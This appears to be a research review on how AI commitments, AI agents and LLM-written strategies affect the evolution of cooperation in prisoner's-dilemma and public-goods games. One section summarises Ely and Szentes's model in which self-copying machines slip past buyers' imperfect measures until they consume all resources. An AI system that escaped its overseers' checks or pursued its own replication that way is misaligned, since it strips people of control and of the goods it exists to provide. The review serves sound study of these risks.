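Ao and Wu therefore consider players who see a partner's AI only with probability ρ. A commitment can't influence a partner who doesn't see it, but it still leaves the user open to cheats. The first person to adopt the moral AI gets 6 only from conditional cooperators who notice it, so the threshold rises to 1/(6ρ). If players see the partner's AI half the time, the threshold is one third, and a population that starts with 40 per cent conditional cooperators settles at 33 per cent instead of 17. With the standard payoffs, they prove this for any ρ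 above one third. For lower values, they show only that selfish players never do worse than conditional cooperators.

Occasional failures of the constraint have the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI fails one time in five, leaving its user free to defect, and only she knows when this happens. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with her because she will probably have to cooperate too. If her partner has an unconstrained AI, he is probably selfish, so she defects when she can. This protects her from some cheats, so the moral AI is worth adopting until conditional cooperators fall to one seventh of the population, and selection against them continues for longer. Ao and Wu keep the failure rate below one third in this example because a less reliable constraint might attract selfish players, who could earn trust and then cheat whenever it failed.

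In this model, anything that makes the moral AI more attractive to conditional cooperators leaves fewer of them in the end. A clearer label and a slightly imperfect constraint both have this effect.

### The right to refuse a partner

In Ao and Wu's third variation, players can refuse a partner after seeing that partner's AI. If either refuses, both get a payoff o, which is less than 3, and neither gets another partner.

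In one equilibrium, everybody adopts the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who has not. A selfish player with an unconstrained AI would get only o, so he adopts the moral one. Everyone then gets 3, so selection against conditional cooperators ends, whatever their share of the population.

Other equilibria still favour selfish players. Suppose that o = 0.5 and 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, 70 per cent of whom have the moral AI. One in six users of the unconstrained AI is then a conditional cooperator. A conditional cooperator with the moral AI therefore expects a utility of 1 from dealing with one of these users, compared with 0.5 from refusing. She accepts everyone, and selfish players keep their lead of 0.81.

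The right to refuse can even hurt conditional cooperators when they are rare. Suppose they are 10 per cent of the population. If nobody can refuse, nobody adopts the moral AI and both types earn the same. If players can refuse and o = 0.5, there is also an equilibrium in which all conditional cooperators adopt it and refuse everyone else. They get 3 in one meeting out of ten and 0.5 in the others, for an average of 0.75. Selfish players get 1 from each other and average 0.95. A conditional cooperator still prefers this equilibrium, because b raises her average utility to 1.05, but her type's share of the population shrinks. In Wang and Wu's model of partner choice, by contrast, people who left a bad partner could pair up with a better one.

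No equilibrium puts conditional cooperators ahead, so the right to refuse can at best preserve their share.

An AI with a conditional rule might achieve the same without any refusals. Ao and Wu's moral AI cooperates with everyone, including cheats. They also cite 2004 work by Tennenholtz in which players submit computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. Such programs can sustain cooperation in a one-shot dilemma. Suppose a conditional AI cooperated only with agents that followed the same rule. Its users would get 3 from each other and 1 from people with unconstrained AIs, who could not cheat them. Selfish people would want the conditional AI too, because with an unconstrained one they would get only 1 from conditional AI users. Everyone could then cooperate and both types would get 3, if each agent could verify the other's rule.

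### AI agents as extra players

Other researchers treat AI agents as additional members of the population. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models humans who play the one-shot dilemma with each other and with AI agents. "Samaritan" agents always cooperate. "Discriminatory" agents recognise what a human is about to do, and cooperate only with cooperators. Humans sometimes copy another player's action, with a probability that depends on how much more or less that player earns. A parameter β measures how strongly earnings affect imitation.

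Both kinds of agent can make humans cooperate, but in different ways. A discriminatory agent gives a cooperator 3 and a defector 1, which makes cooperation more profitable. A Samaritan gives a defector 5 and a cooperator 3, which makes defection more profitable, but it also serves as an example that people may copy. The equations for very large populations imply these thresholds with the standard payoffs:

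| β | Chance of copying someone who earns 2 less | Samaritans needed for all humans to cooperate | Discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 18% of all players | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 86% | 50% |
| 5 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 50% |

The Samaritan threshold is 1 − e^(−β(T − R)). The preprint gives a different short formula, which does not follow from its full formula.

Samaritans therefore work better where people give little weight to earnings, and discriminatory agents work better where people give them a lot. Booker and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 humans. The journal version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro et al., 2024), adds that people who can tell AI agents from humans cooperate more when they ignore the AI agents' earnings. This is easy to understand for Samaritans, which earn little because defectors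 exploit them.

These models track actions and omit preferences. If preferences spread according to material payoffs, Samaritans would harm hidden conditional cooperators, because each Samaritan gives selfish players 2 more. Discriminatory agents could help the conditional cooperators, but only because the model assumes the agents can read people's intentions.

### When the AI itself reproduces

In Ao and Wu's model, AI spreads only when people choose it. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study machines that build copies of themselves. Firms buy the machines and supply them with electricity, and each machine's software determines how much of its output is new machines and how much is goods for people. An efficient machine makes one replacement and then produces goods. Small copying errors occasionally create a machine that makes more than one replacement.

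If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that make too many copies of themselves, so firms don't give those machines enough electricity to multiply. If buyers know nothing about the software, such machines spread until they use all the electricity to make more machines and people have nothing to consume.

Ely and Szentes prove that this second outcome is also the only stable one when buyers see a very accurate but imperfect measure of each machine's copying. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 of a machine in either direction, with large errors less common than small ones. A machine that makes 1.05 copies then produces a suspiciously high reading one time in eight. If buyers destroy its copies whenever this happens, its line shrinks by 8 per cent a generation. A machine that makes 1.01 copies produces such a reading only one time in 200, so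 its line grows by about 0.5 per cent a generation.

The theorem does not establish how fast this happens. A line growing at 0.5 per cent a generation takes about 140 generations to double. If the measure were never wrong by more than 0.01, even the fastest-growing line would take about 14,000 generations. The result also requires errors to become steadily rarer towards the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, then by the same formula buyers could make every line of over-copying machines shrink.

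Better information has opposite effects in the two models. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers use it to avoid buying harmful machines. In Ao and Wu's model, it leads more conditional cooperators to give up their defence against cheats.

### Selection among language-model agents

Researchers can also run selection directly on artificial agents. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* introduced one such design in 2025, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied it to four newer language models. Each model wrote strategies for the repeated dilemma, 25 each under instructions to be aggressive, cooperative and neutral. A model from the same company then turned the strategies into code.

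Each simulated agent has one of the three attitudes, hidden from its partners, and plays each match with a randomly drawn strategy of that kind. Matches last 1,000 rounds and use the standard payoffs. Attitudes that earn more tend to spread through a population of 12 agents until only one is left. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, repeated the experiment with four Chinese models and used a single model to write all the code, so that differences in coding skill could not affect the comparison.

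The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs, when the models received a direct description of the game. In half of the conditions, each move had a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at start, no errors | 4 of 12, errors | 8 of 12, no errors | 8 of 12, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
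| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, aggressive strategies did worse than chance for every model. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies, for example, earned about 1.1 a round because their partners stopped cooperating. Its cooperative strategies earned 3 a round with each other. Errors removed most of the cooperative strategies' advantage and sometimes reversed it, since an accidental defection can set off retaliation between two cooperative agents.

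These results are weaker evidence about selfish preferences than they seem. A selfish player who wants the highest payoff would cooperate for most of a long game, whereas a model told to be "aggressive" often writes a strategy that badly hurts its own earnings. Some of the cooperative agents' success came from facing these badly written strategies. When the models criticised and rewrote their strategies, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 91 per cent as much as its cooperative ones, up from 61 per cent. In runs that started with equal numbers of each, the aggressive strategies took over 23 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent.

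The difference between cooperative and neutral agents means little, because the two nearly always cooperate with each other. Among the Chinese models, the cooperative attitude won most often in six of 12 combinations of model and instructions. After another model rewrote the code for about a tenth of the strategies, it won most often in nine. The differences between companies are also uncertain. Five hundred runs accurately measure how one set of 75 strategies behaves, but the same model might have written a rather different set if asked again.

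*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much less cooperation in larger groups. Each of 512 simulated users had an AI assistant that ran on one of three language models and was told to be either "collective" or "selfish". The assistants played 20-round games in groups of four or 64, and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round. Users then tended to copy the model and attitude of those who had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish assistants came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

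Group size matters for two reasons. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. And an agent in a pair can punish a cheat by defecting in return, while an agent in a group of 64 can do so only by withholding its contribution from everyone. Neither Willis and colleagues nor Zúñiga Bolívar let agents refuse a partner or pay to join a group, so their experiments do not test the right to refuse or screening.

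In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), language-model agents played ten rounds of a game about sharing a restaurant bill, then imitated one another. Defecting agents took over by the second iteration when the researchers did not specify the size of punishments, but larger punishments made agents switch to cooperative strategies. The agents always followed their assigned strategies, so the experiment resembles an ordinary simulation of fixed strategies.

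*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) describes the artificial agent most like a conditional cooperator, the "Bayesian Reciprocator". It values other players' payoffs only to the extent that it believes they are cooperating in the same way. It infers their hidden preferences from their actions, both in repeated games and in single interactions that others can observe. In an evolutionary competition, it sustained cooperation and did better than existing fixed strategies. A far-sighted selfish agent that imitated the Reciprocator until the last round would be a harder opponent.
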